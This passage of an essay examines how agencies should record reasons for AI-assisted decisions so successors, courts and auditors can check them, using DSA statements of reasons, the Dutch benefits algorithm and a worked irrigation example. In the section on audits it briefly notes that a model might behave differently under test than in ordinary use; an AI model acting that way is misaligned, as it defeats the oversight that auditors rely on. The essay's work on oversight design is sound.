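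Brandes built two records to show these limits. In one, annotators had split two to one on the label for an item in a dataset. He changed the dissenting vote to agreement and described the decision as unanimous. The false record passed all his checks and would have satisfied a careful reader. Only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker did not write, such as the annotation platform's, would expose it.

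The other record truthfully describes a wrong decision. A system takes a rule for changes made to a clinical trial after it has begun enrolling patients and applies it to a change that researchers made before enrollment began. This record also passes the checks, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the listed dates will find the mistake. A successor is much better off with this record than with the false one.

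He also measured which defects ordinary format validation catches. Validation software compares a record with a schema, a description of the fields it must contain. He made 164 copies of three invented records and introduced one defect into each copy. Validation rejected only the 51 copies from which he had deleted a field that every record must have. It accepted the other 113, in which he had emptied a field, removed one needed only for that type of case, or broken a link between two fields.

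The figure of 51 in 164 is not a detection rate, because Brandes chose how many copies to make of each kind and designed the other defects to get past the schema, as he makes clear. His additional checks caught all 113 of those defects, but he had written the checks to do so.

Two simpler results are more worrying. He emptied a record as far as the schema allowed, leaving no claim, rule, explanation or route of challenge, and it still passed validation. The five example records he distributed with his format also passed all the checks, although he had generated them from a template. The records of a dispute over a label and of a decision to admit a piece of software contained the same route of challenge, word for word.

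### What 25 platforms wrote

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host other people's content to give reasons when they restrict a post or an account. Online platforms must also file these reasons, without personal data, in the European Commission's public database, where readers can compare them. In November 2026 the database held more than 4.7 billion statements of reasons.

Brandes first examined the database's form, which has 35 fields. A platform that fills it in properly can fully answer four of his ten questions (who decided, on what material, under which rule and with what result) and partly answer two more. The form has no place to explain why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it.

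He then took one statement from each of 25 platforms, chosen in random order and including Reddit, Airbnb and Twitch. The form has a field for explaining why the content falls under the rule, and he had expected most platforms to use it well. Eighteen of the 25 statements had no such explanation anywhere in their free text. Most of the 18 repeated the rule or category, or described the platform's procedure.

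Of the other seven statements, six gave a reason such as "Photo Quality Issue", which is narrower than the general rule but doesn't identify what was wrong with the photograph. Only one stated a fact about the particular item. A store had removed a browser extension because it requested two named permissions that it did not use, and anyone with the extension could check that. Under a stricter test that accepts only such facts, 24 of the 25 statements failed.

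Brandes points out that making a field compulsory does not ensure a real answer, and some platforms had plainly filled in the form just to get past it. One entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another said it did not know the content's date and had copied the date of the decision so that it could upload the statement.

The sample can't show how common empty reasons are across the database. Twenty-three of the statements came from a single day, and a small marketplace counted as much as a platform that files millions of statements. A language model graded the statements and a separate one reviewed the grades. Brandes then checked them all, but no other person graded the statements. The gap between 18 and 24 also shows how much the result depends on the reader's threshold.

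He examined the public entries, not the letters that users received. The law requires those letters to explain how to contest the decision, so the database doesn't show that users were left without a remedy. Platforms may also keep better files for their own staff.

A more basic limit is that he ran no user study. He argues from what readers need, and nobody has yet tested whether people do better with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one.

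### Experiments with people who inherit a design

Software engineers have studied a similar question for decades in research on design rationale, or notes on why designers built something as they did. A programmer who changes a system after its designers have left is in much the same position as the new official.

In an experiment published in 2000, 17 people from companies and universities worked on realistic changes to two complex control systems. On one system, those who had a document explaining the design were significantly faster and made fewer mistakes. On the other, the results were inconclusive. The explanation was written after the design, which *Chenery* would forbid. A later explanation can evidently help a reader make changes, even though it doesn't reliably show what the designers were thinking.

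*Applying Empirical Software Engineering to Software Architecture* (Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which 50 master's students made design decisions after the requirements had changed. Both individuals and teams decided more effectively when they had the documented reasons for earlier decisions, but no more efficiently. A successor has a similar job, because she also has to work out which old decisions still make sense in new circumstances.

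*The value of design rationale information* (Falessi, Briand and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with 75 master's students in total. The value of an item of design rationale depended on its type, such as an assumption or a related requirement, and on the reader's task. If designers documented only the items that readers needed at least half the time, the document would be about half its full size.

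*Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997) reports research by Karsenty on designers reusing an earlier mechanical design. The rationale documents answered 41 per cent of their questions. The designers had to find the other answers elsewhere, which a model's successor may not be able to do.

This evidence is encouraging but thin. The experiments were small, and most of the subjects were students working on engineering problems, not on decisions about people. *Design rationale* (2008) reviewed more than 30 years of research and found that many projects, if not most, had received little or no empirical evaluation. That may not have changed much, since *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) still cites the 2013 experiments on the value of each kind of information. People wrote the reasons in all of these experiments, so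 the results can't show how well readers would cope with reasons written by a model.

An agency could get better evidence by giving 30 trainees the recorded reasons for 100 old decisions and giving another 30 only the outcomes. Both groups would then decide the same 20 new applications, and the agency would compare their answers with those of experienced staff. If the two groups did equally well, the reasons would be adding nothing a newcomer could use.

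### Reasons that would fit any case

Boilerplate used to be easy to spot because officials pasted the same paragraph into every letter. A language model can word each refusal differently and mention the applicant's name, the date of her letter and the documents she enclosed, so the paragraph looks specific to her even if its only ground is that the evidence was insufficient. An official could easily mistake a fluent paragraph for a considered reason even if it contained no more reasoning than the obviously inadequate "#DEI" that Ascher quotes as ChatGPT's analysis of the plastics grant.

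Searching for repeated text won't find boilerplate that is worded differently each time. An agency could take the reasons for ten refusals, remove the names and dates, and ask someone to match each one to its file. If they can't, the reasons would fit any of the cases. The test would be unfair where the cases are alike. If a camera filmed 500 drivers passing a red light, for example, one sentence could honestly explain all 500 decisions.

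Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, worries about how text that takes little effort to produce affects the officials who sign it. He describes a plan in Nevada to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The system drafts a recommendation from the hearing transcript and the evidence. The human referee signs the draft if he agrees with it. Otherwise he has to revise it, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

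Agreeing is therefore much less work than disagreeing. And if the five minutes include the referee's review, he has time to read the draft but hardly any to read the transcript. An error may then be hard to correct, because a court that hears a further appeal can't replace the referee's judgement on the facts with its own. Pasquale cites such errors in orders that the staff of two federal judges drafted with generative AI. The orders misquoted state law and mentioned people who had no part in the case.

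Pasquale argues that in many cases the person who signs a decision should also have to think it through, and he finds support in Australian law. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a dispute over land that First Nations women held sacred, a minister had relied on a summary of what people had written to him. The court held that he had to know what they had actually said and form his own view of it. Pasquale expects a minister to consider the main arguments himself, but not to read every page of a 700-page submission. American courts look more at the explanation than at whether anyone gave the case real thought.

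The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* (2026) suggests a counterargument, although it is about clerks and legal scholarship and doesn't defend machine-written rulings. Clerks draft many judicial opinions. According to the post, this is unobjectionable because an opinion matters as an institution's act, no matter who wrote it. By that reasoning, an agency's reasons would count as its own even if a model drafted them.

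Who wrote the paragraph matters less to a successor than whether anyone checked it against the file. A referee who had read the transcript could correct a false statement before it entered the record and add the reason this claimant lost when a similar one won. Pasquale also values a decision-maker's empathy for the person who loses. That empathy matters for fairness to claimants, but it does little to make a record more usable.

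It is hard to prove afterwards that an official thought about a case. Pasquale discusses "thoughtfulness audits", an idea from the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who had doubts about them because they cost money and rubber-stamping is hard to define. An agency could run a narrower test by inserting known errors into a few drafts each month, counting how many the referees catch, and correcting the rest before any ruling goes out. If the referees catch three errors in 20, a later reader should treat their signatures as very weak evidence that they checked the drafts.

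### True reasons that nobody can follow

The opposite problem arises when a record is specific and true but nobody can understand it. The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows what happens when officials must act on a result without knowing how a system reached it. *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, Cofone's essay for the law blog Balkinization, describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm for most of the 2010s to flag possible fraud in claims. The algorithm gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims without any information about why the system had assigned the scores. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

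The reviewers never knew why the system had flagged a family, so they could not have helped a later investigator find out. She would need the family's data and the algorithm as it stood on the day. The algorithm was self-learning, so one year's version might not have existed the next year unless somebody had saved it. If she had both, she could change the nationality in each file and count how many families the system would no longer flag. With only the scores, she could compare how often the system flagged different groups, but she couldn't tell any one family why it was flagged.

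Giving the reviewers the full calculation might not have been enough. A system might add up points for 200 factors and flag any claim that scores 70 or more. If a family's claim scores 70.5 and 40 of the factors each contribute at least one point, removing any one of those 40 would bring the score below 70. An official could truthfully cite any of them as the factor that made the difference and still not know whether the family had done anything wrong.

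The list would still help readers spot factors that might be unlawful. Anyone who saw dual nationality on it could ask whether the law allowed its use, without understanding the other 199 factors. A long and unreadable record is worth keeping for checks like this, even if it can't serve as the explanation.

Caputo describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which new technology forces government to become more sophisticated and so harder for courts and legislators to follow. He hopes AI can also help by explaining technical matters in plain terms and identifying the assumptions that overseers need to check. This might work for an engineering report, because an expert can compare the summary with the original. If a model summarises its own 200-factor calculation, nobody can readily make that comparison, so the agency would have to test the summary as it would any other stated reason.

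People don't need to follow the calculation if they can check the result another way. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) mentions a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that judges whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule. An official can check that judgment by reading the comment, but she has no similar way to check a system's prediction that a family will commit fraud.

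Human decision-makers also struggle to explain themselves. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Cox (2026) discuss Cox's argument that judges struggle especially when they are unsure what they ought to do. But a judge can write that she found the case close and say which consideration decided it, and her successor can use that explanation. In the 200-factor system, by contrast, no single factor accounts for the final half-point.

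If an agency can't put a system's grounds into usable form, it could still use the system to choose which claims to examine, and have an official decide each claim on grounds she can state. The Dutch reviewers might have done this if they had treated the score as a prompt to look for evidence and cleared the family when they found none.

The agency could instead replace the system with a simpler rule that people can apply. The rule might make more mistakes, but the relevant comparison is how many remain after correction. Out of 10,000 claims, a complex model might get 600 wrong and a one-page rule 900. If claimants and officials understand the rule well enough to correct half of its mistakes, but can correct only a tenth of the model's, 450 mistakes remain under the rule and 540 under the model. The agency can estimate both correction rates by planting known errors in a sample of files and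 seeing how many its staff find under each system.

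## Who enforces the duty and what it costs

An agency has little reason to keep a usable record if nothing happens when it doesn't. Courts have been able to enforce the duty to give reasons because somebody could sue, a judge independent of the agency read the reasons, and the judge could order a remedy. All three conditions held in Walter Bachowski's case. If judges had refused to hear him, the Secretary of Labor's letter would have remained the only explanation.

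Glicksman and Hammond (2017) point out in *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand* that people never challenge the vast majority of agency actions, because the matter is too small or because they must choose which challenges to pay for.

### What a judge can order

Besides remand and vacatur, a judge can issue an injunction, which orders officials to do or stop something. Clopton, Sohoni and Stiglitz (2024), in *Nationwide Injunctions and Federal Regulatory Programs*, explain that a court can punish officials for contempt if they disobey an injunction, whereas vacatur only removes the decision's legal effect.

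A court can cancel an agency's decision without stopping the activity it allowed, as happened in the dispute over the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The Army Corps of Engineers had granted an easement for the pipeline without properly considering how controversial its environmental effects were. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld the cancellation of the easement but overturned an order to shut the pipeline down and empty it, so the company kept pumping oil without the easement.

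Judges can also leave a flawed decision in force while the agency reconsiders it, which lawyers call remand without vacatur. According to *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment*, a Yale Law Journal article, the appeals court in Washington began doing this in the 1970s, when it worried that cancelling a whole rule over a minor mistake could derail an important programme. In *Allied-Signal* (1993), the same court told judges to weigh the seriousness of the flaw against the disruption that cancelling the rule would cause.

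Sometimes even the challengers prefer this remedy. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should have considered costs before it regulated hazardous emissions from power plants. As Glicksman and Hammond describe, most of the electricity companies that had sued then asked the appeals court to leave the rule in place, because they had already invested in equipment to comply with it and were recovering the cost. The EPA reissued the rule within months, using cost data it already had.

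Two legal disputes affect how much a challenger can gain. Government lawyers have begun to argue that the APA doesn't authorise judges to cancel rules. Some scholars agree, reading its phrase "set aside" to mean only that judges must disregard an unlawful rule in the case before them. If they are right, an agency that loses to one company could go on applying the same badly explained rule to everyone else. The other dispute is over when a challenger can appeal. A trial court's remand order usually doesn't count as final, so a challenger who won only part of what she wanted may have to wait for the agency's new decision. Sanders (2025), in *The Shadow Rule*, accepts that this saves judges' time and gives agencies room to correct their errors, but thinks it hampers litigants and can weaken environmental protection.

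Remedies are harder to choose when an AI system has decided a million claims. Caputo warns that cancelling all the decisions could leave claimants' cases unresolved and overwhelm the staff who must redo them, even though the flaw may have affected only some. He thinks it may often be better to send the decisions back to the agency without cancelling them (remand without vacatur), unless the AI systematically refused people who were entitled to benefits. He also suggests narrower orders, such as requiring the agency to fix one fault or submit to an outside audit. If the case files name the model version, a judge could cancel only the refusals made by a faulty version.

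### What agencies do after they lose

Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott studied cases that appeals courts sent back to agencies in the 1980s. They reported in 1990 that agencies made major changes in 40 per cent of them, a figure lawyers still cite. Agencies finished almost two-thirds of the reconsiderations within a year, but one in ten was still pending nearly five years later.

That leaves many cases in which the challenger won but gained little. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes one, in which UPS challenged how the Postal Regulatory Commission set prices for services that compete with private firms. The court found flaws in the Commission's decision and sent it back. The Commission readopted the same formula with a revised analysis, and the court upheld it. The post's writer had expected the share of major changes to be below 40 per cent, and a brief search turned up no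 recent figures.

Glicksman and Hammond offer case studies and hypotheses rather than a count. They suspect that an agency that loses in court has almost as much freedom as it had the first time, unless it is under a specific, enforceable order. They also suspect that whether it acts quickly or stalls depends partly on whether the result suits the current President. They contrast the power-plant rule, which the EPA reissued in President Obama's last year, with a petition to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos. The EPA promised to answer the petition by February 2014, then repeatedly moved the deadline until a court ordered a final decision by March 2017.

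Clopton and colleagues are more reassuring about whether agencies obey. They interviewed and surveyed officials at more than a dozen agencies, who described complying with court orders in good faith as their highest priority but were frustrated by vague wording. Officials may well describe themselves more favourably than an outsider would, but their complaint about vagueness is useful to a judge who wants better records. The judge can order an agency to explain why it rejected airbags, for example, instead of ordering it to "explain further" and leaving it to decide what is missing.

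By the time a case comes back from court, the agency has often closed the file and moved the people who worked on it to other jobs. The official who has to reconsider the decision may know only what those people wrote down.

### Whether review slows government down

Many scholars think that courts have made rulemaking slow and rigid, an effect they call ossification. Thomas McGarity argued this in his 1992 article, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. An agency that expects a lawsuit tries to answer every objection that a judge might take seriously, so each rule takes longer and officials become reluctant to revise old ones.

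Caputo argues that the duty benefits companies that take part in one rulemaking after another. These companies send detailed technical comments to support a later *State Farm* challenge. The agency's lawyers concentrate on those comments, because a million form letters from the public are unlikely to produce a lawsuit. Agencies also negotiate in advance with the companies most likely to sue, and write their explanations to survive a remand rather than to be clear. Part of this account is supported by Clopton and colleagues' interviews, in which officials said their paramount interest was to achieve their programmes' goals by making rules as resistant to legal challenge as possible.

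In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee concluded that procedural requirements did not seriously interfere with agencies' ability to issue rules. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they found that the Interior Department kept issuing regulations in large numbers and fairly quickly from 1950 to 1990.

These studies weaken the general claim but do not disprove it. Nobody can count the rules that agencies never proposed for fear of a lawsuit, and an average over thousands of routine rules can hide long delays in the few that industries fight hardest.

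Caputo's main example, the three-year revision of the limit on fine particles in the air, belongs to that contested group. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9 and explained the change in a 200-page preamble, although the APA requires only a "concise general statement".

According to Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, the EPA's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that a limit of 12 was inadequate but disagreed on what should replace it. Most favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority favoured 10 to 11. After the change of administration, the EPA asked the appeals court in Washington to cancel the standard the agency had set, in a case that 25 states and many business groups had brought. Associated Press' *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026) reports that the judges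 unanimously refused in June 2026, finding that the agency's arguments "lack merit".

The EPA can still replace the standard, but it will have to make a new rule and explain it. Officials justified the limit thoroughly in 2024, and it therefore remained in force after they left. This doesn't show that the justification needed 200 pages or three years, and Caputo may be right that much of the effort was defensive. But any assessment of the procedure should weigh that effort against the protection it gave people who had relied on the limit.

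### When drafting is cheap and reading is not

The length of a preamble used to be a rough sign of how much work officials had done. A language model can now draft 200 pages in an afternoon, and opponents can use one to draft their objections just as fast. Caputo reports that AI-generated comments are already flooding rulemakings.

Reasons are no faster to read when a model writes them. If a benefits agency's model writes reasons for 100,000 decisions a month and an official needs ten minutes to check each one against its file, checking them all would take nearly 17,000 hours a month, or about 120 full-time staff.

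Caputo argues that checking is generally cheaper than producing, because an agency can reuse an audit across many cases and automate parts of it. The cost of oversight could then grow more slowly than the number and complexity of decisions. He accepts that experience could prove this wrong. If audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the models, he writes, his proposed dossier is just "another sediment layer" on top of the existing procedure.

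He could be right about volume, because officials can check a sample. If they check 400 decisions chosen at random, which takes about 67 hours, and find that 5 per cent are wrong, the true rate is probably between 3 and 7 per cent. A sample of 400 is enough for this whether the agency made 100,000 decisions or ten million. But a sample this size is poor at finding rare faults. If an error affects 50 of the 100,000 decisions, the sample has only about an 18 per cent chance of including even one of them. The people affected are much better at noticing such an error, so an agency that samples still needs a way for them to complain.

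The agency could have another model read all 100,000 and send the doubtful ones to staff. This would cost little, but a model built in a similar way might fail to flag the original model's bad arguments.

According to a contributor to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, a court is unlikely to ask how an agency used AI if the rule rests on evidence, responds to the significant comments and gives a coherent explanation, unless something outside the rule suggests too much reliance on AI. An agency can use a model to produce a coherent explanation and a reply to every comment with little effort. Evidence is harder to fake, but a judge has to read the record to check it.

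### Decisions that nobody contests

All of this assumes that somebody objects. Suppose a city uses a model to choose which 200 of its 5,000 restaurants to inspect each week. The restaurants it skips won't complain, and a diner who falls ill won't know that the model skipped that restaurant. Three years later, an official takes back the job of choosing and finds that the model hardly ever sent inspectors to one district. She needs to know why, but no lawsuit has forced the city to record the reasons.

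Courts would probably not have helped. American judges usually decline to review how an agency sets its enforcement priorities, and Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that judicial review is sporadic and concentrates on individual errors, while an algorithm's faults tend to be systemic. Even where people can sue, an agency can avoid a ruling on its reasons by giving in to everyone who does. A successor could notice this in the complaints file. If the agency reversed itself before the hearing in 48 of 50 challenged cases, the unchallenged decisions probably contain the same fault.

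**Internal agency rules** can be enforced without a lawsuit. Haim argues that an agency's own guidelines, quality checks and management shape its decisions more than outside law does. He points to US disability benefits, where repeated reforms and court cases failed to fix the problems, while internal efforts to improve accuracy and consistency have sometimes worked better. He also wants agencies to design how staff work with an algorithm's output, not just declare that a person remains involved. In the restaurant example, the city could require the inspection office to save each week's list with the model's reasons, and to send inspectors to ten of the skipped restaurants, chosen at random.

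The manager who wrote such a rule can also drop it, perhaps when staff are short. Haim names resistance, misaligned incentives and conflicting goals as obstacles, and notes that agencies can amend guidance without a laborious procedure and need not publish the documents behind it. Courts sometimes hold agencies to their own rules, but only if somebody sues. A successor should therefore ask for every dated version of the rule and compare it with the logs. For example, if the rule requires ten random visits a week and the log has none since March, she can tell that the checks stopped then.

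Companies that develop the models also have internal rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should keep their work legible to people, and that a model that works very fast may have to take active steps so that people can oversee it. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models should limit the side effects of their actions and tell people about them. A model that follows these principles could leave notes that no agency rule required, which may help a successor.

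They are still instructions to a model, and they give her no rights. The developer enforces them, mainly through training, and can revise them. An agency can also leave the model little room to comply, as Justin Fox did when he limited ChatGPT's reasons for the humanities grants to 120 characters. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) regards such documents as rule-making by private companies and argues that careful procedures cannot give the companies the public authority they lack. He recommends public rulebooks with stable change logs, and impartial review of decisions that can correct the rule as well as the result. A successor could use the change logs to check whether the model's notes became less detailed after a particular revision.

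Caputo proposes that judges adopt **deference to audit**. An agency would document its AI system in the dossier, test and monitor it, and have an independent body verify that it met set standards. Judges would then presume that the technical part of the agency's decisions was reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy in general. An agency that skipped the audit would face more sceptical review.

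Caputo proposes that each agency run its own audit unit, with outside checks by the Government Accountability Office, inspectors general or the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A central office would examine the systems that affect the most people or the most serious interests. He admits that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the colleagues they check, and that the outside bodies would need more technical staff.

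The incentive is weak for the city's inspection list, because deference helps only an agency that expects to be in court. But auditors don't need a plaintiff, so the city council could require the audit. An operator could defeat it by choosing which cases the auditors see, and a supplier could defeat it by refusing them access. The model might also behave differently under test than in ordinary use. A successor can check for all of these problems by drawing her own sample from the live decisions. If the audit reported an error rate of 2 per cent and she finds 9 per cent, she should distrust the audit and any decision that relied on it.

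Under a rule that an unrecorded decision has no effect, an agency's decision wouldn't take effect until the agency had filed its record. Currently, a badly explained decision normally takes effect and stands until a judge sets it aside, and as Brandes notes, the remedy for an explanation too thin to review is to obtain more explanation. American law already has something similar to the stricter rule for regulations, since an agency generally can't enforce a rule that it should have published in the Federal Register and didn't, except against people who actually knew about it.

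Software could apply the rule without a judge. The city could store its records with an outside registry, which would return a receipt for each one, and the inspectors' system would not load a weekly list without a receipt. Nobody would need to complain, because the inspectors would have no list to work from until the city had stored its records.

The consequence of a missing record should depend on the decision. If a benefits agency stops a payment without filing a record, the payment should continue, which gives the agency a strong reason to file. If it refuses a new application without one, treating the refusal as having no effect leaves the application pending, so the applicant needs a deadline after which she can demand a decision. A café owner shouldn't lose a permit because the city forgot to file, so the city should bear the burden. Inspectors who find rats must be able to close a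 kitchen at once and file the record the next day.

An operator could get around the rule by calling the model's output a recommendation, which needs no record, and having staff follow it every time. Whoever administers the software could also switch off the check. A successor would notice either one by comparing the registry with records of what happened. If the city made 10,400 inspections last year and the registry's lists account for only 9,100, then 1,300 inspections have no recorded reason.

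The registry can't check whether a reason is real or boilerplate, so the city could file "routine rotation" for every restaurant and receive a receipt each time. Auditors would still need to read a sample of the entries, but the city could not have left the registry empty.

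## A worked example of handing decisions back from an AI system to people

Suppose an irrigation district has followed a strict filing rule like that for three years, so no water gate moves until an outside registry has the reasons on file. The district and its figures are invented. An AI system divides the water among 400 farms on 300 days a year, making 120,000 decisions annually. The growers then vote to replace the system with a board of five people, none of whom made any of the earlier decisions.

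Systems like this may not be far off. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, describe an agent that uses a language model to decide each day how much water a field should get. The model proposes an amount, software simulates the effect on the soil, and a fixed program makes the final choice within limits that the model can't change. In a test on past data from Michigan, Texas and Colorado, the agent used about 51 per cent less water than a replay of the historical schedules, though no crop depended on its choices. Sharing water between farms is also harder to justify than watering one field, because in a dry week giving more to one grower leaves less for another.

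### One cut in supply

Two pumps lift water into the district's east branch, which serves 80 farms. Together they can deliver 48,000 cubic metres a day. In the first summer pump 2 began to overheat whenever it ran above half speed, so the system limited the branch to 36,000. On 14 July of the second summer, growers on the branch ordered 45,000. The system cut the supply to 70 farms, including farm 212. The evening before the cut, it filed this record with the registry, along with the time and the model's version.

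| Part of the record | Entry for farm 212 |
|---|---|
| Question | How much water should farm 212 get on 14 July? The grower ordered 800 cubic metres. Orders on the branch come to 45,000, and the pumps may deliver 36,000. |
| Material | Orders received by 6 p.m. on 13 July; the crop list of 1 February, which has farm 212 growing onions; the pump temperature log; the level of the branch's storage pond (90,000 cubic metres); the forecast (38 °C, no rain) |
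| Rule | Orchards get their minimum supply first, because a dead tree takes years to replace. Other crops share the rest in proportion to their orders. The orchards have ordered their minimum, 9,000, which leaves 27,000 for orders of 36,000, or 75 per cent. |
| Alternatives rejected | Run pump 2 faster: it might fail, and a replacement takes ten days to arrive. Draw on the pond: it holds the orchards' minimum supply for ten days, in case a pump fails. Water half the farms each day: onions have shallow roots and would suffer in this heat. |
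| Result and duration | 600 cubic metres instead of 800, for 14 July only |
| What it does not establish | That the order was excessive, or that the farm's yearly entitlement has changed |
| Conditions it depends on | Pump 2 still overheats above half speed; the crop list is correct |
| Route of challenge | The grower can ask the district office to recheck the decision within two years. If the cut was wrong, the district credits the farm with water. |

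Most of the rows answer the ten questions Brandes proposed, and the rejected alternatives were added. The rule and the alternatives were the same for all 70 farms, so the system can write them once and link each farm's record to them.

### A grower complains

The winter after the board takes over, the grower at farm 212 complains that on 14 July her neighbour got all the water he ordered while she lost a quarter of hers. The board can answer from the record that the neighbour grows apricots and orchards came first. To confirm that the system followed this rule, the board checks the 80 gate meters, which the system doesn't control. They show that ten orchards received their full orders and the other 70 farms received 75 per cent of theirs.

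The grower then adds that she had planted pear trees on part of her land that March and had written to tell the office. The record shows that the system used the crop list of 1 February, so it knew nothing about the trees. The office has her letter. Her trees needed at least 200 cubic metres a day, and the board works out what she should have received:

- The orchards' minimum rises from 9,000 to 9,200, which leaves 26,800 for everyone else.
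- The remaining orders fall from 36,000 to 35,800, so each grower gets about 74.9 per cent.
- She gets 200 for the trees and about 449 of the other 600 she ordered, or 649 in all.

She was therefore about 49 cubic metres short that day. The board credits her with the water and repeats the calculation for the 29 other days of cuts that summer. It then searches the office's letters and finds eleven more growers who had reported new trees after 1 February, none of whom had complained. If the record had included the rule but not the date of the crop list, the board would probably have checked the arithmetic, found it correct and turned her down.

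She could complain only because the district had kept a way to do so after it retired the system. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, proposes a checklist for withdrawing AI systems that includes preserving their decision logs and letting people keep challenging old decisions. He cites the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which 2021 government reports indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments.

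### Continuing the reserve in a drier year

The board's first summer is drier than any the system had managed, and the board has to decide how much water to hold in the pond. The logs show that the system never let the pond fall below 90,000 cubic metres. If the board had only that figure, it would probably keep to that minimum.

The record from 14 July shows that the reserve was set at 90,000 cubic metres to cover the orchards' minimum supply for the ten days a new pump takes to arrive. In this year's heat the trees need 11,000 cubic metres a day instead of 9,000, so that reserve would last only about eight days. The board raises it to 110,000 and rings the pump supplier, because delivery times change. If delivery now took fourteen days, the reserve would have to be 154,000.

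So far the board has applied the system's rule to new facts. But the extra 20,000 cubic metres has to come from growers establishing spring vegetables, and the system never had to take water from seedlings to fill the pond. The board knows why trees came first, but it has to judge for itself whether that reason still holds when seedlings would lose water. If it decides to spare the seedlings and keep a smaller reserve, it is changing the policy, so it should record its own reasons and consider the orchard owners, some of whom may have planted trees because they were relying on the reserve.

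### Dropping the pump limit

The board would also like to lift the limit of 36,000 cubic metres a day on the east branch. The record of that limit dates from June of the first summer. Pump 2 has a worn bearing and overheats above half speed, and the limit is to apply until somebody repairs the pump.

An invoice in the office shows that a contractor replaced the bearing in the February before the third summer. Nobody entered the repair in the data the system read, so it kept to the limit for another whole summer. If that summer had 30 days like 14 July, the growers needlessly went without 270,000 cubic metres. The board can find this mistake because the record states a condition that someone can check.

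An engineer runs pump 2 at full speed for a day, and it stays cool. The board then searches the records for other decisions that relied on the limit. It finds that the system had been sending the west branch the water that the east branch couldn't pump, and that 25 growers there had planted thirstier crops because of it. The board therefore raises the limit to 42,000 this summer and 48,000 next summer, which gives the western growers a season to adjust. It files the invoice and the engineer's readings with its decision, and the whole job takes two days.

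A general limit like this isn't a decision about any one farm, so the system needs somewhere to keep the reasons for it. Mímir has a suitable kind of note, a short principle that the agent writes when the same kind of mistake recurs, with the circumstances, exceptions and supporting evidence. Liu and colleagues designed these notes to guide the model's later proposals, but a successor could read them too.

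### The same limit with no reason

Now suppose the only entry is "East branch: maximum 36,000 cubic metres a day". Programmers often inherit settings like this. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a blog post on recording software designs, argues that a newcomer who doesn't know the reason for a past decision can only accept or change it blindly.

If the board keeps the limit, the growers lose up to 9,000 cubic metres on every hot day. Dropping it would do no harm, but only by luck, because the same limit could have been set to protect a weak stretch of canal bank, and the extra water might then have flooded the farms below. It could also have been set to keep a promise to leave water in the river for a town downstream.

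The board can investigate, but this is slow. Someone notices that the limit began the day after pump 2's third overheating alarm. That is a good clue, though the bank might have slipped in the same week. An engineer walks the bank each morning for six days while pumping rises by 2,000 cubic metres a day. Two members of the board read old contracts and telephone the town. After a fortnight they are fairly sure that the pump was the reason, and they file this as their own reconstruction.

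With the reason on file, the same decision took two days. If the system left 50 unexplained settings and each took a fortnight, the board would need nearly two years to decide on them all. In practice, the board would leave most of them alone, including any that no longer served a purpose.

### How many records the board should read

The board has opened only the records it needed, and it wants to know whether the others are any good. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, one year's 120,000 records would take 40,000 hours. All three years would take 120,000 hours, or about 70 years of one person's work, so the board reads a sample.

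Suppose 1 per cent of the records are bad, meaning that they contain a mistake a reader could find by comparing the entries with the listed material. The probability that *n* randomly drawn records are all good is 0.99 to the power *n*. For a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one bad record, the board needs this probability to be below 0.05, which requires at least 299 records. Reading that many takes about 100 hours, or 20 hours for each member.

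This assumes that readers notice every bad record they open. If they notice only 60 per cent, each record has a 0.6 per cent chance of exposing a problem. The board must then read 498 records, which takes 166 hours, before 0.994 to the power *n* falls below 0.05.

The 60 per cent is a guess until the board tests its readers with planted errors. An agency could test the officials who sign a model's drafts in the same way. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend counting false alarms as well, because a reader who rejected everything would find every error. If the board's readers find 60 of 100 planted errors, their true rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. At 50 per cent the board would need to read 598 records, so about 600 would be prudent. The test measures only how well readers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought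 to plant.

The calculation also assumes that the board draws the records at random from the whole archive and that readers are equally likely to miss any bad record. A sample of the whole archive may contain few of the records the board cares about. If the system cut 70 farms on 30 days each summer, it made 6,300 cuts in three years, and a random 299 of the 360,000 records would include about five of them. The board should draw a separate 299 from the cuts alone. If the supplier changed the model every year, the board may also want 299 from each version.

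If the board finds nothing wrong in 299 records, and its readers notice every fault, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the records are bad. That could still mean more than 3,000 bad records across the three years. If it finds one bad record, it knows there is a problem but not how large, and has to read more.

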